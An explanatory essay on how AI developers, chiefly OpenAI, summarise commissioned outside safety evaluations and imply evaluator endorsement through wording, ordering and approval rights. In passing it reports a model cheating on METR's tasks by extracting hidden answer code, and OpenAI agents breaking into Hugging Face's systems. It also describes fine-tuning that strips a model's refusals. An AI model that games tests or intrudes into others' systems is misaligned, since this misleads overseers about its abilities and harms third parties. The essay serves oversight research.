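# Implied endorsement when AI developers summarise outside evaluations they commissioned

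## What commissioned evaluations are and what an outside evaluator can agree with

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. They also bring in outsiders, who run their own tests or check the company's. Work that outsiders do at the developer's request is a commissioned evaluation, whether or not they are paid, and the person or organisation that does it is an outside evaluator. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do without human help, accepts no payment, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it access to their models.

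The developer then describes the evaluation in its own safety document, often near its conclusion that the model is safe enough to release. Readers can easily infer that the outside evaluator shares that conclusion. The evaluator may well share it, but it may also disagree, or have no view because nobody asked.

### System cards, risk reports and the reasons for bringing in outsiders

Developers usually summarise outside evaluations in a system card, called a model card for some releases, which they publish with a new model. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the research institute Simula, defines system cards as technical reports on how developers build, evaluate and deploy AI systems. A recent example is OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), which covers a family of three models whose flagship is GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of it presents OpenAI's own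 results, on topics from health advice to hacking, with short passages on what outside organisations found. OpenAI introduces it as "a detailed report of the work we did", and the "we" is accurate because the developer writes the card and decides how to arrange its contents.

A risk report is a developer's written argument, based on evidence, about how much risk its models pose. A system card mostly lists results for one release. Anthropic dated one risk report February 2026 and updated it that May, according to *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*.

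Developers commission outside evaluations partly to learn about their models and partly to make people trust their results. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how testers who were trying to make GPT-4o misbehave caught it imitating the voice of the person talking to it. The paper also says that independent experts strengthen trust by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest". In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA argues that public trust in the results depends on independence, because a company may go easier on itself than an outsider would. The wording of a summary matters so much because an outside name in a system card is there to reassure readers as well as inform them.

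### Three forms of commissioned evaluation

In OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which appeared that November, the company sorts its work with outsiders into three forms.

In an *independent evaluation*, an outside team uses its own methods to test a model for a dangerous capability and reaches its own assessment. The team works with the model directly, often using an early checkpoint (a version saved before release) and sometimes a version with fewer safety restrictions. Some teams also see the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, which can show whether the model is underperforming on purpose. The team produces a set of results, usually with an interpretation. Irregular, a security company, ran three sets of hacking tests on GPT-5.6 Sol and found, for instance, that the model solved 19 of the 197 challenges in the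 newest set.

In a *methodology review*, the developer runs the tests, and outsiders read the test designs, transcripts and draft results and make recommendations. OpenAI chose this form for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, because few outsiders have the equipment needed for the central experiment, which was training the model to be as dangerous as possible. METR (2025), one of the reviewers, made 17 recommendations and did not evaluate the merits of releasing the model. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that someone who only reads about a test cannot catch errors that appear when it runs.

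In *probing by subject-matter experts*, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and answer a survey. For GPT-5 and the earlier ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave a panel a version that refuses nothing and asked them to work through biological scenarios they devised themselves. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves, compared with a novice. OpenAI uses their scores and comments in its assessment and reports them in the system card. It mentions no separate report by the panel, so the public learns the experts' opinion only through OpenAI's account.

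### One evaluation, from scope to paragraph

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a test gets into a system card, because METR's report and OpenAI's summary of it both came out on June 26, 2026.

According to Ahmad and colleagues, a developer's own staff usually make the first decisions about an evaluation's scope, since they know the model best, and the outside evaluators then widen or sharpen it. In this case, METR (2026) used a suite of software tasks to estimate a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It concentrated on capability and largely left aside alignment (whether the model's aims and conduct are what its makers intended). Scope is the first point at which a summary can shift the meaning, since "METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol" is true but much broader than what METR set out to measure.

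Access also matters, because outsiders often test an early version of a model. Ahmad and colleagues warn that such results can go out of date once the developer improves the model or adds safeguards, so a correct statement about the tested version may be wrong about the one on sale. METR avoided that problem because OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint, along with a "railfree" variant, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire. But a questionnaire makes the developer a source of some of the evaluator's evidence. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" during METR's earlier work on GPT-5 made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. A developer that later cites the evaluator as support is therefore partly citing its own statements.

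The measurement itself went badly, in an informative way. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same setup; on one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result therefore depended on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
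| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | METR gives none |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* likens this to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. METR considered none of the numbers robust. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI, and judged that the model was not far beyond the existing state of the art. It therefore did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research, or that it reached "Critical" for AI self-improvement, the top level in OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities.

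OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's text before METR could publish it. This review could also have changed the meaning, although METR reports that its conclusions and tone did not change.

The paragraph in the card comes last. OpenAI labels it as its own summary and links to METR's full report. OpenAI reports that the cheating rate was unusually high and that METR did not trust the measurement, and it passes on METR's judgement about automated research. Transformer credited OpenAI with describing the misbehaviour openly. The summary is fairly good, which makes its remaining differences from METR's report more instructive. OpenAI leaves out the three estimates. Between METR's finding and METR's judgement, it inserts its own explanation that the cheating may reflect better instruction-following and greater persistence. The words "We believe" mark this explanation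 as OpenAI's, but a hurried reader could miss them. OpenAI also describes METR's judgement as drawing on reports of incidents. METR discussed those incidents when it wrote about the model's behaviour, but did not cite them as grounds for its view on automated research.

The most important gap is between METR's position and OpenAI's conclusion, at the top of the card, that none of the three models reaches "High" in AI self-improvement. METR took a position only on Critical. High is a lower bar, so OpenAI's conclusion is a stronger claim than the one METR supported. OpenAI never writes that METR agrees about High, and it even leaves out METR's view on Critical, which would have helped its case. But the section on self-improvement ends with a mention of METR, so a reader who remembers OpenAI's conclusion could easily assume that METR agreed with it.

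### Findings, methods, risk and release

"METR agrees with OpenAI" could mean at least four things.

An outside evaluator could agree with the measured findings, for example that the model solved 19 of 197 challenges. Outsiders can check such findings by rerunning the developer's tests to see whether they get the same numbers, which the Frontier Model Forum calls replication testing.

Agreement could mean agreement with the methods. Someone can accept a score and still think the test is poor. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of "capture the flag" exercises in computer security, which may test real attacking skill or only a knack for puzzles. METR makes a similar distinction in its own report, where it stands by its arithmetic but declines to treat the result as a sound measure of the model.

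Agreeing with the developer's **risk conclusion** is a bigger step, because it means judging what the evidence as a whole shows. Evaluators sometimes draw such conclusions in their own name. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, about a later OpenAI model, Irregular judged that offensive use "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", while noting that the attacks did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Other outsiders assess the developer's reasoning directly, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a holistic review, and they need to see much more to do so. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of an internal critique, and key employees sat for interviews. An expert who has spent a few days with a chatbot and a survey form is not in a comparable position to assess the developer's reasoning.

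Finally, in the **decision to release**, a company weighs factors that no capability test covers. OpenAI argued that wide access to GPT-5.6 would help people who defend computer systems, and it began with a limited preview because the US government asked it to. An internal advisory group made a recommendation on the safeguards, and the company made the decision. OpenAI reports no opinion on whether to release the model in its passages on METR, Irregular and Apollo Research (which tested the model for deception). A holistic reviewer can partly address this question by checking whether the reasoning behind a decision is sound, but the soundness of the reasoning doesn't determine how much risk is worth accepting, or for whose benefit.

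An outside evaluator can agree with the findings without agreeing with the decision to release the model. An invented case shows how readers infer that agreement anyway. A developer asks a laboratory, Calder Bio, to test whether a new model can solve problems in virology. Calder sets 40 problems and the model solves 6. The developer writes in its system card: "Calder Bio, an independent biosecurity laboratory, tested the model on 40 virology problems, of which it solved 6. We concluded that the model poses no serious biological risk, and we are making it available today."

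Calder agrees with the first sentence, since it supplied the numbers. It may also think that 40 problems were too few to settle anything, or that a model that solves even 6 should stay unreleased until the safeguards improve. Although the developer has not misreported Calder's work, the reader concludes that biosecurity experts checked the model and consider it fine to release.

### Implied endorsement

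Implied endorsement occurs when a developer's wording suggests, without stating, that an outside evaluator agrees with the developer's conclusion or decision.

The philosopher Paul Grice described the general mechanism, which he called conversational implicature. Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be helpful and relevant, and they infer whatever would make the remark fit that assumption. In his best-known example, a professor writes a reference for a philosophy student and mentions only good English and regular attendance. Readers infer a criticism the letter never states, because a helpful referee with something better to report would have reported it.

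Readers of the Calder passage reason in the same way and reach a favourable conclusion. They presume that the developer mentions the laboratory just before announcing the release because the laboratory's result supports it. They also assume that the developer would have mentioned any objection from Calder. The second assumption is the weak one, because a company with a product to launch is not a disinterested informant.

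Grice also noticed that a speaker can cancel an implicature without self-contradiction, which gives a test for whether an endorsement is implied or stated. The developer could add "Calder takes no position on our decision to release the model" without contradicting the passage, so any endorsement there is only implied. If it had written "Calder supports our decision", the same addition would be a contradiction, because the endorsement would be stated and the only question would be whether it is true.

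Implied endorsement is different from misquotation and omission. A developer who wrote that the model solved 4 problems would be misreporting Calder, and anyone with Calder's report could prove it. But a summary can imply endorsement even when it matches the evaluator's report word for word. OpenAI's paragraph omits METR's three estimates, but that alone leads nobody to credit METR with an opinion it does not hold. Omission and implied endorsement overlap when the developer leaves out an objection, because this reinforces the reader's assumption that there was none.

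Neither OpenAI nor NTIA measures how much extra weight readers give to an outside name, but both treat the effect as real. OpenAI lists trust in its own evaluations and safeguards among the benefits it hopes to gain from outside evaluators. If the effect is real, implied endorsement uses the evaluator's reputation. Calder consented to run a test, and perhaps to be named in print, but not to vouch for a launch. If the model later does harm, Calder's name will be associated with the decision to launch it.

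METR seems aware of this. It called the GPT-5.6 exercise "an excellent step forward", but warned that the public should not mistake the evaluation for robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. The warning is in METR's own post but not in OpenAI's paragraph, so anyone who reads only the system card will miss it.

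## How a summary comes to suggest agreement

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight (downloadable) model whose methodology review came up earlier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gave the first detailed account of that review on August 5. METR, one of the reviewers, published its own statement on October 23. Readers can compare the two texts line by line and see how ordinary, mostly accurate sentences suggest more agreement than the reviewer gave.

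### The experiment and its reviewers

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards later or cut off a dangerous customer. OpenAI can do neither with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and an attacker can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Developers of other open models had estimated the danger by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this overlooks what the model could do after an attacker retrained it. The team, all at OpenAI, therefore retrained the model as an attacker might.

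OpenAI's researchers imagined someone with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but not the means to build such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another on hacking exercises. OpenAI calls this adversarial or malicious fine-tuning.

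OpenAI compared the retrained versions of gpt-oss-120b with o3, an earlier OpenAI model it had judged to be below "High" in its rulebook for dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored lower on the rest. The hacking version did no better than o3 on any test. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field.

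OpenAI's argument thus has two steps: the retrained model is roughly no more capable than o3, and o3 is below the High threshold. Experiments can support the first step, but the second also depends on where OpenAI sets that threshold, and the outside reviewers had much less input on that.

The three reviewers were METR, SecureBio (a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology) and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has studied AI agents that exploit software flaws. They read an early draft of the paper and details of the training data, and they questioned the researchers in a one-hour session. According to METR, the results in that draft came from a different OpenAI model, o4-mini. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b in light of the reviewers' recommendations, then told METR which recommendations it had adopted. METR checked OpenAI's account against the published paper.

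### "Validate" and "confirm"

OpenAI writes that it engaged the three "to independently review and validate" its method. This describes what they were hired to do without saying what they concluded. But to validate a method is to find it sound, so readers who aren't told that the reviewers failed to validate it will assume that they did. OpenAI could have added, without contradicting itself, that the reviewers withheld judgement, so by Grice's test the endorsement is implied rather than stated.

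METR describes its own work more modestly, saying that it "reviewed" the method and made recommendations. Its opinion was fairly favourable, since it found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six changes it considered urgent. Someone who reads "validate" as "METR thought the experiment was reasonable and helped to improve it" is roughly right. But METR never certified the method, and it reported a remaining concern about how OpenAI defines its risk thresholds.

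"Confirm" has a similar effect, because it presupposes that whatever someone confirms is true. One of METR's urgent recommendations was to train the model on data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures. METR classed this as elicitation, which means trying to draw out the most dangerous performance a model can give. In the card, OpenAI describes the same step as testing similar data "to confirm no harmful uplift". This wording makes an attempt to find danger sound like a check that there was none. The result was reassuring, since the model stayed below the expert baseline for debugging procedures even with the additional data.

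OpenAI went further in its November 2025 post on external testing. It said the review had "demonstrated the value of methodological confirmation" and that outsiders were better employed on "confirmation of the claims" than on repeating the experiments. According to METR, the reviewers had started from a draft method and some results from another model. They could improve how OpenAI would test gpt-oss-120b, but that is not the same as confirming what OpenAI later claimed about it.

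### Pooled counts

OpenAI reports that the reviewers submitted 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked as high urgency. These totals combine recommendations from three reviewers with different expertise, so readers can't tell from the card alone whether OpenAI acted on most of METR's recommendations or very few.

METR published its own part of the tally. By its count, OpenAI implemented eight of its 17 recommendations, including five of the six high-urgency ones, and partly addressed the sixth. OpenAI implemented five of the seven recommendations on elicitation, which involved pushing the model harder on existing tests, but only two of the six that asked for additional evaluations and benchmarks. METR also made three requests for information, of which it counted one as fulfilled, and suggested one low-priority safeguard, which OpenAI did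 not adopt.

Subtracting METR's figures from OpenAI's totals should leave the figures for SecureBio and Kang:

| | OpenAI's total for all reviewers | METR's count of its own | Remainder for SecureBio and Kang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations made | 22 | 17 | 5 |
| Of these, high urgency | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Recommendations adopted | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Of these, high urgency | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Of these, lower urgency | 2 | 3 | −1 |

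The subtraction gives impossible results: six urgent recommendations out of five, and minus one adopted. It treats the 22 as the sum of what the reviewers submitted, which is how OpenAI presents it. Counting METR's partly addressed item as adopted would raise METR's adopted total to nine and leave two adopted recommendations for the other reviewers, three of them urgent, which is also impossible. The public counts cannot be reconciled, and neither account contains an explanation.

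METR writes that OpenAI said in the model card that it had incorporated nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but that figure appears in neither the PDF nor the web edition of the card. The card does contain the number nine, but it refers to the urgent recommendations of all three reviewers combined. An appendix lists the adopted changes in ten bullet points, while the main text gives 11 recommendations. Some bullet points cover several changes, and OpenAI does not say which reviewer asked for each change.

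The discrepancies don't show that OpenAI inflated its record. For METR's recommendations, METR counts eight and attributes a count of nine to OpenAI, a difference of only one. But even with a full tally from the reviewer who made most of the recommendations, an outsider cannot verify the totals. Pooling also associates every reviewer's name with the whole result. A reader who trusts METR may take "nine of 12" as a measure of METR's satisfaction, and a biologist may take it as a measure of SecureBio's.

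OpenAI is more open about the urgent recommendations it rejected. It lists all three, with reasons:

- A reviewer wanted every evaluation to use "best-of-N" scaffolding, in which the model makes several attempts and keeps the best. OpenAI had already tried this in part and expected little gain from rerunning everything.
- A reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds, because the test covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it as a safety signal that nothing else provided.
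- A reviewer proposed a way to estimate how far open models could fill the gaps where closed models refuse to help. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks used for testing, so the comparison would reveal little.

Readers can judge these reasons for themselves, which they could not have done from METR's statement because none of the three matches any of METR's six urgent items. A developer that wanted only to look good could have reported "nine of 12" and left out the reasons.

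OpenAI did not adopt 11 of the 22 recommendations, and the card covers only three of those 11. In November, OpenAI wrote that it had "provided rationales for those we did not adopt". METR reports that it received such explanations for its own recommendations, but the public has neither the other eight recommendations nor OpenAI's reasons for not adopting them.

### Partial adoption counted as full

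The two accounts differ most clearly on METR's high-urgency recommendation to provide clear criteria for classifying a model as High and to justify both the criteria and the use of ProtocolQA.

In one of OpenAI's own tests, on the unwritten know-how of biological work, every model scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none scored above 80%, the score of the experts' consensus answers. The models reached expert level by the first standard but not the second, so the score means little until OpenAI decides which standard counts. According to METR, o3 had exceeded expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. On these results, o3 would qualify as High if passing three were enough, but not if a model had to pass all four.

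OpenAI listed this recommendation as implemented. It wrote that it had "clarified the preparedness criteria", kept ProtocolQA as a required part of the assessment, edited the paper accordingly and rerun o3 on the test with certain websites blocked.

METR disagrees, writing that OpenAI has not published clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would need to exceed, or any justification for them. OpenAI did describe the decision as "a holistic process". Wallace and colleagues use that phrase in the paper to explain that they are not making the final judgement on risk, which also depends on threat models, safeguards and other matters. METR raised the point again after the paper was published. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it registered them.

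OpenAI has a partial defence. Its rulebook openly allows for holistic judgement, as METR acknowledges. In response to METR, OpenAI explained that ProtocolQA measures the ability to detect errors, which its other tests do not. The card also gives an indicative threshold of 36.4% for one new test, and no model reached it. Someone at OpenAI could honestly call this clarifying. But METR had asked for criteria that let an outsider see what would make a model High. Readers of the card still can't work out which combination of scores would have done so, so "partially addressed" fits the published record better than "clarified".

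This affects the whole argument, because the claim that o3 is below High depends on those criteria. METR adds that OpenAI never asked it to judge whether the justification for the thresholds was valid, only whether OpenAI had explained that justification clearly and gathered the evidence properly. METR's review therefore supports the way OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with o3 much more than it supports the conclusion that either model is below High.

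The list has only two headings, implemented and not adopted, so it cannot show partial adoption, and several other entries fit it poorly. OpenAI counts the request to clarify its assumptions about attackers with few resources as implemented, but leaves the cost estimates for later. Scaffolding appears under both headings because OpenAI tried a stronger version in its hacking tests but declined to use one everywhere. The decision to keep ProtocolQA also appears twice, as part of an adopted recommendation and as the reason for rejecting another. "Expert baseline clarity" is also listed as implemented, yet OpenAI describes the 54% baseline for ProtocolQA as the experts' consensus in the card and as the 80th-percentile expert's score in the paper.

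The reviewer's tally is also open to question. METR had asked for graphs showing how performance in biology and hacking changes when the model gets more computing time or more attempts. It counted this recommendation as implemented but noted that OpenAI had supplied such graphs for only one evaluation. Wallace and colleagues also plot success on hacking challenges against the number of attempts, and estimate that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. OpenAI's description of graphs for "both bio and cyber" is therefore more accurate on this item. Whether a recommendation has been adopted is partly a matter of judgement, so it helps to have both sides' accounts.

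### Unstated scope

OpenAI set limits on what the reviewers could recommend. According to METR, a recommendation was in scope if it concerned eliciting dangerous capabilities or adding evaluations, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out in 14 business days with data that OpenAI could obtain. OpenAI mentions none of these limits in the card.

The time limit of 14 business days changes the meaning of the numbers most. If METR had thought that the experiment needed a two-month study with human volunteers, that proposal would have been out of scope and would not have been counted among the recommendations made or refused. OpenAI acted on nine of 12 urgent items, but the 12 included only concerns that it could address before a launch a few weeks away. A reader who sees the figure may conclude that OpenAI dealt with most of the reviewers' serious concerns.

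The limit was reasonable for a company that wanted advice it could use, since reviewers with unlimited scope might have proposed a whole research programme. But advice that fits a launch schedule is different from an opinion on whether the evidence is good enough to launch, and readers can't tell from the card which one OpenAI asked for.

METR also says that it did not judge the merits of the release or assess the model's capabilities as a whole. The experiments covered biology and hacking, two of the three dangers that OpenAI tracks, but not the third, AI self-improvement. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider people with more resources than the imagined attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the result for others to build on. METR's review was about the methods, one of the four things an evaluator might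 agree with.

The order in which OpenAI presents the material encourages readers to think the outside experts agreed with its conclusions. The gpt-oss model card discusses the experts directly after the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion that the model did not reach High capability. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), suggests agreement more strongly. It reports that the retrained models could not reach High capability, then that outside experts reviewed the method and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations, and then that "these findings informed our decision to release" the models. The findings are OpenAI's own test results, but because the experts are mentioned between the results and the decision, a reader can easily assume they supported the release.

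Even an expert reader, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, found it unclear from the card what the reviewers thought of the overall interpretation of the results. He was glad that OpenAI had sought the feedback, and its choice of experts did not seem cherry-picked to him. But he could only guess that the reviewers were mostly happy with the quality of the evaluations once OpenAI had made the changes, which is close to what METR later published.

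Greenblatt's views show how someone can approve of an evaluation's methods without accepting the conclusions drawn from it. He was reasonably happy with the evaluations and tentatively supported the release, but he did not accept that the tests ruled out High. He put the chance that gpt-oss-120b would in retrospect qualify as High at about 25%, and the chance for o3 at 35%. If one of the reviewers had held the same views, OpenAI could have published the same summary. Greenblatt wanted future reviews to also ask the experts what they think of the overall interpretation.

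### A later test in SecureBio's paragraph

Besides reviewing the method, SecureBio tested the retrained model with standard question sets, long biological design tasks, exercises for AI agents and manual attempts to draw out dangerous answers. OpenAI summarises these tests in one paragraph, under a heading about evaluations by external safety experts.

The paragraph begins with SecureBio's finding that the retrained gpt-oss-120b generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight Chinese model that nobody had retrained for the comparison, but remained below o3 in reliability and depth. OpenAI then adds that R1-0528 had been the strongest open model available at the time, and that the web-browsing set-up used for it had created some uncertainty. OpenAI therefore ran its own comparisons, and writes that these "confirmed" that two newer open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, had become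 competitive with the retrained gpt-oss-120b.

The case for release relied heavily on that last sentence. OpenAI wanted to show that gpt-oss-120b would not significantly advance the dangerous biological abilities of open models. Taken alone, SecureBio's result made that claim harder to support, because the retrained model had beaten the best open model in the comparison. Wallace and colleagues put the lead at about three to five points on four automated SecureBio tests. The newer models resolved most of this problem, but they came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis. The paragraph therefore opens with SecureBio's finding and closes with OpenAI's response to it, all under the outside evaluator's heading.

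OpenAI had good reason to run the extra tests, since its competitors had released newer models, and it labels the tests as internal. Its conclusion may well be right. If anything, SecureBio's comparison understated the danger of the other open models, because OpenAI had not put R1-0528 through the same malicious training as gpt-oss-120b. But OpenAI reports its own tests in the same section as SecureBio's findings and uses the word "confirmed", although SecureBio had found nothing about Qwen or Kimi. Someone skimming the section will think that biosecurity experts found gpt-oss-120b to be no great advance on other open models. A separate heading for the internal tests would have prevented this.

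The paper and the card also differ on how the retrained model compared with o3 in SecureBio's evaluation. Wallace and colleagues report that it performed similarly to o3 on average across the four automated tests. According to the card, it "remained below" o3. Both statements can be true, because the card covers a wider range of tasks. OpenAI uses o3 as its reference point for what falls short of High, so trailing it is more reassuring than matching it. The card's summary of SecureBio's work includes only the more reassuring comparison.

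### Seventy-nine days

METR's statement appeared 79 days after the card. Until then, readers had to rely on OpenAI's version of what METR had been asked to do and how it judged the response. METR gives no reason for the interval, but it discloses that OpenAI had to approve the statement and had one reference removed.

The delay mattered more than it would have for an ordinary product, because by late October anyone who wanted gpt-oss-120b could have downloaded it and OpenAI could not take it back. Public attention had also come early, and OpenAI's launch-day announcement described the review in less detail than the card did. In the card, OpenAI reported adopting "11 of 22" recommendations. In the announcement, it wrote that "three independent expert groups" had reviewed the method and made recommendations, "many of which we adopted". According to the card, one of those groups was a single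 person, Daniel Kang. Near the top of the announcement, OpenAI said only that external experts had reviewed the methodology, and the technology news site heise online repeated that short version in *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

Each version is true, but the details that limit the experts' support are cut first, and the fact that experts were involved is always kept. Most people who remember only that fact will have no reason to look for a correction published 79 days later.

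METR's statement had little visible effect on OpenAI's wording. In the November post, 27 days later, OpenAI wrote that the assessors had highlighted "decision-relevant gaps which were addressed", although METR had publicly explained that OpenAI had only partly addressed one of the most important. The web edition of OpenAI's model card differs from the PDF in small ways, such as correcting a misspelt name and adding a sentence on how OpenAI got around other models' refusals. It's unclear whether OpenAI made these edits before or after METR's statement, but a copy from June 2026 still listed the criteria for High as clarified.

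## Who controls what evaluators may say

An evaluator's silence is a sign of agreement only if the evaluator was free to object. OpenAI's outside evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements so that the company can show them confidential material, and those agreements can give OpenAI a veto over what the evaluators publish.

### OpenAI's contract terms

In an appendix to its November 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI printed three excerpts from its agreements, which it calls "illustrative". Two refer to the evaluator as a "Supplier" and the third as a "Researcher", so the excerpts may come from different agreements, and an evaluator may have signed one version without the other.

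The excerpt on publication lets a Supplier use its own results for research, academic papers and teaching, provided the use is not commercial. The Supplier must not reveal OpenAI's confidential information without OpenAI's prior written agreement, and must submit the text to OpenAI for written approval before any publication or disclosure.

The agreement defines confidential information very broadly. The definition covers what the Supplier learns about OpenAI's business and technology, and also "the Supplier Work Product", meaning whatever the evaluator produces under the contract. An evaluator that designs and runs a test must therefore treat the results as OpenAI's confidential information. The terms of the agreement are confidential too.

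Under the excerpt on publication, results from "Non-Public Models" are also confidential. The term covers any version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the evaluator's proposed publication date. If OpenAI never released an early checkpoint, results from it would stay confidential under this clause even after the finished model went on sale.

The Researcher excerpt is less restrictive. Confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain trade secrets. Researchers may also publish non-commercial work on a generally available model without OpenAI's written approval. But two years is a long time to wait when the dispute is about a paragraph that people read in the week of a launch.

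### From launch day to correction

Suppose Calder Bio, the invented laboratory that gave a model 40 virology problems, had signed the Supplier terms. A few weeks before the launch, it reports to the developer that the model solved six problems and warns that 40 are too few to support any conclusion about risk. Both the score and the warning are Calder's work product, so Calder must keep them confidential, but the excerpts put no such duty on the developer.

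On launch day the developer publishes the score but leaves out the warning. Because the score became public through no fault of Calder's, it no longer counts as confidential, but the warning still does. The developer's choice of what to publish therefore also determines what Calder can safely repeat. Calder can confirm the summary but can't add the warning it omits.

Calder drafts a correction and submits it for approval. The excerpts contain no deadline for a reply, no duty to give reasons and no way to appeal, although the full agreements might. Approval the same afternoon would do little harm, but if the developer takes a month, most of the people who will ever read about the evaluation will already have done so. If the developer refuses, the public never learns that Calder wrote a correction, and because the terms are confidential, Calder may not be allowed to explain that it needed permission.

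Calder could try to get round this by running its 40 problems on the released model, as any customer can. But that model may refuse virology questions that the test version answered, and customers may not see the chain of thought that some evaluators can read. Results from a different version would not show whether the developer had described the original results fairly.

Calder's silence would therefore look the same whether it agreed with the summary or was still waiting for permission to dispute it.

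The developer can also choose whether to mention an evaluation. In answer to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI wrote that it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which in practice leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for some control over what its evaluators publish. They may handle a version of a model that answers any request, however harmful, and they may see technical details that a competitor would pay for. Evaluators also make mistakes. OpenAI writes that it reviews publications "to ensure both confidentiality and factual accuracy", and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that came out after such a review.

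But those two grounds are a policy, and the contract language on publication, at least in the published excerpt, would let OpenAI refuse for other reasons. Factual accuracy can also be in dispute, as it was over OpenAI's criteria for High. OpenAI could have enforced its own view of accuracy and struck out METR's criticism, but it approved the criticism, which counts in its favour.

### What METR discloses about its reviews

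METR's gpt-oss statement opens with a "note on independence" that discloses the non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's review. In a footnote, METR adds that the review did not change its conclusions but did lead to one material edit.

METR originally described how the published paper differed from an earlier draft when discussing its request for clear criteria for High. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because OpenAI treats the content of pre-release drafts as confidential.

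The deletion left METR's conclusion in place but removed some of the evidence for it. Readers can't see how OpenAI's text changed between the draft and the final version, which might have helped them judge whether METR was fair. The deleted comparison also concerned the point on which the two organisations disagreed most. If METR's agreement has the two-year limit and the draft contains no trade secrets, METR could restore the comparison around mid-2027.

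METR's report on GPT-5 and its later report on GPT-5.6 Sol went through a similar review without changes to their conclusions. These cases suggest that OpenAI uses its power over METR's reports with restraint. They are weaker evidence of how it treats evaluators who are less well known or who don't publish notes on the process. Outsiders also can't tell how often OpenAI blocks reports, because a blocked report leaves no public trace.

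The editing went further in August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research reported on a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (October 2026), OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

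Edits to emphasis are hard for readers to assess. A report can keep every finding and still become less alarming if a worrying result moves from the opening to the eighth page. Readers who can't see the earlier draft have to trust the evaluator that the changes were harmless. METR and Redwood did at least tell readers that they had made such edits.

### Payment, access and the next invitation

An evaluator may also soften its report without the developer asking, most obviously for financial reasons. OpenAI pays evaluators directly, subsidises their use of its models, or both, and it states that "No payment is ever contingent on the results". That promise rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but a developer can still hire someone else for the next evaluation.

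Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure on evaluators. METR takes no money from developers, but it needs a developer's permission to study an unreleased model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone tells them so.

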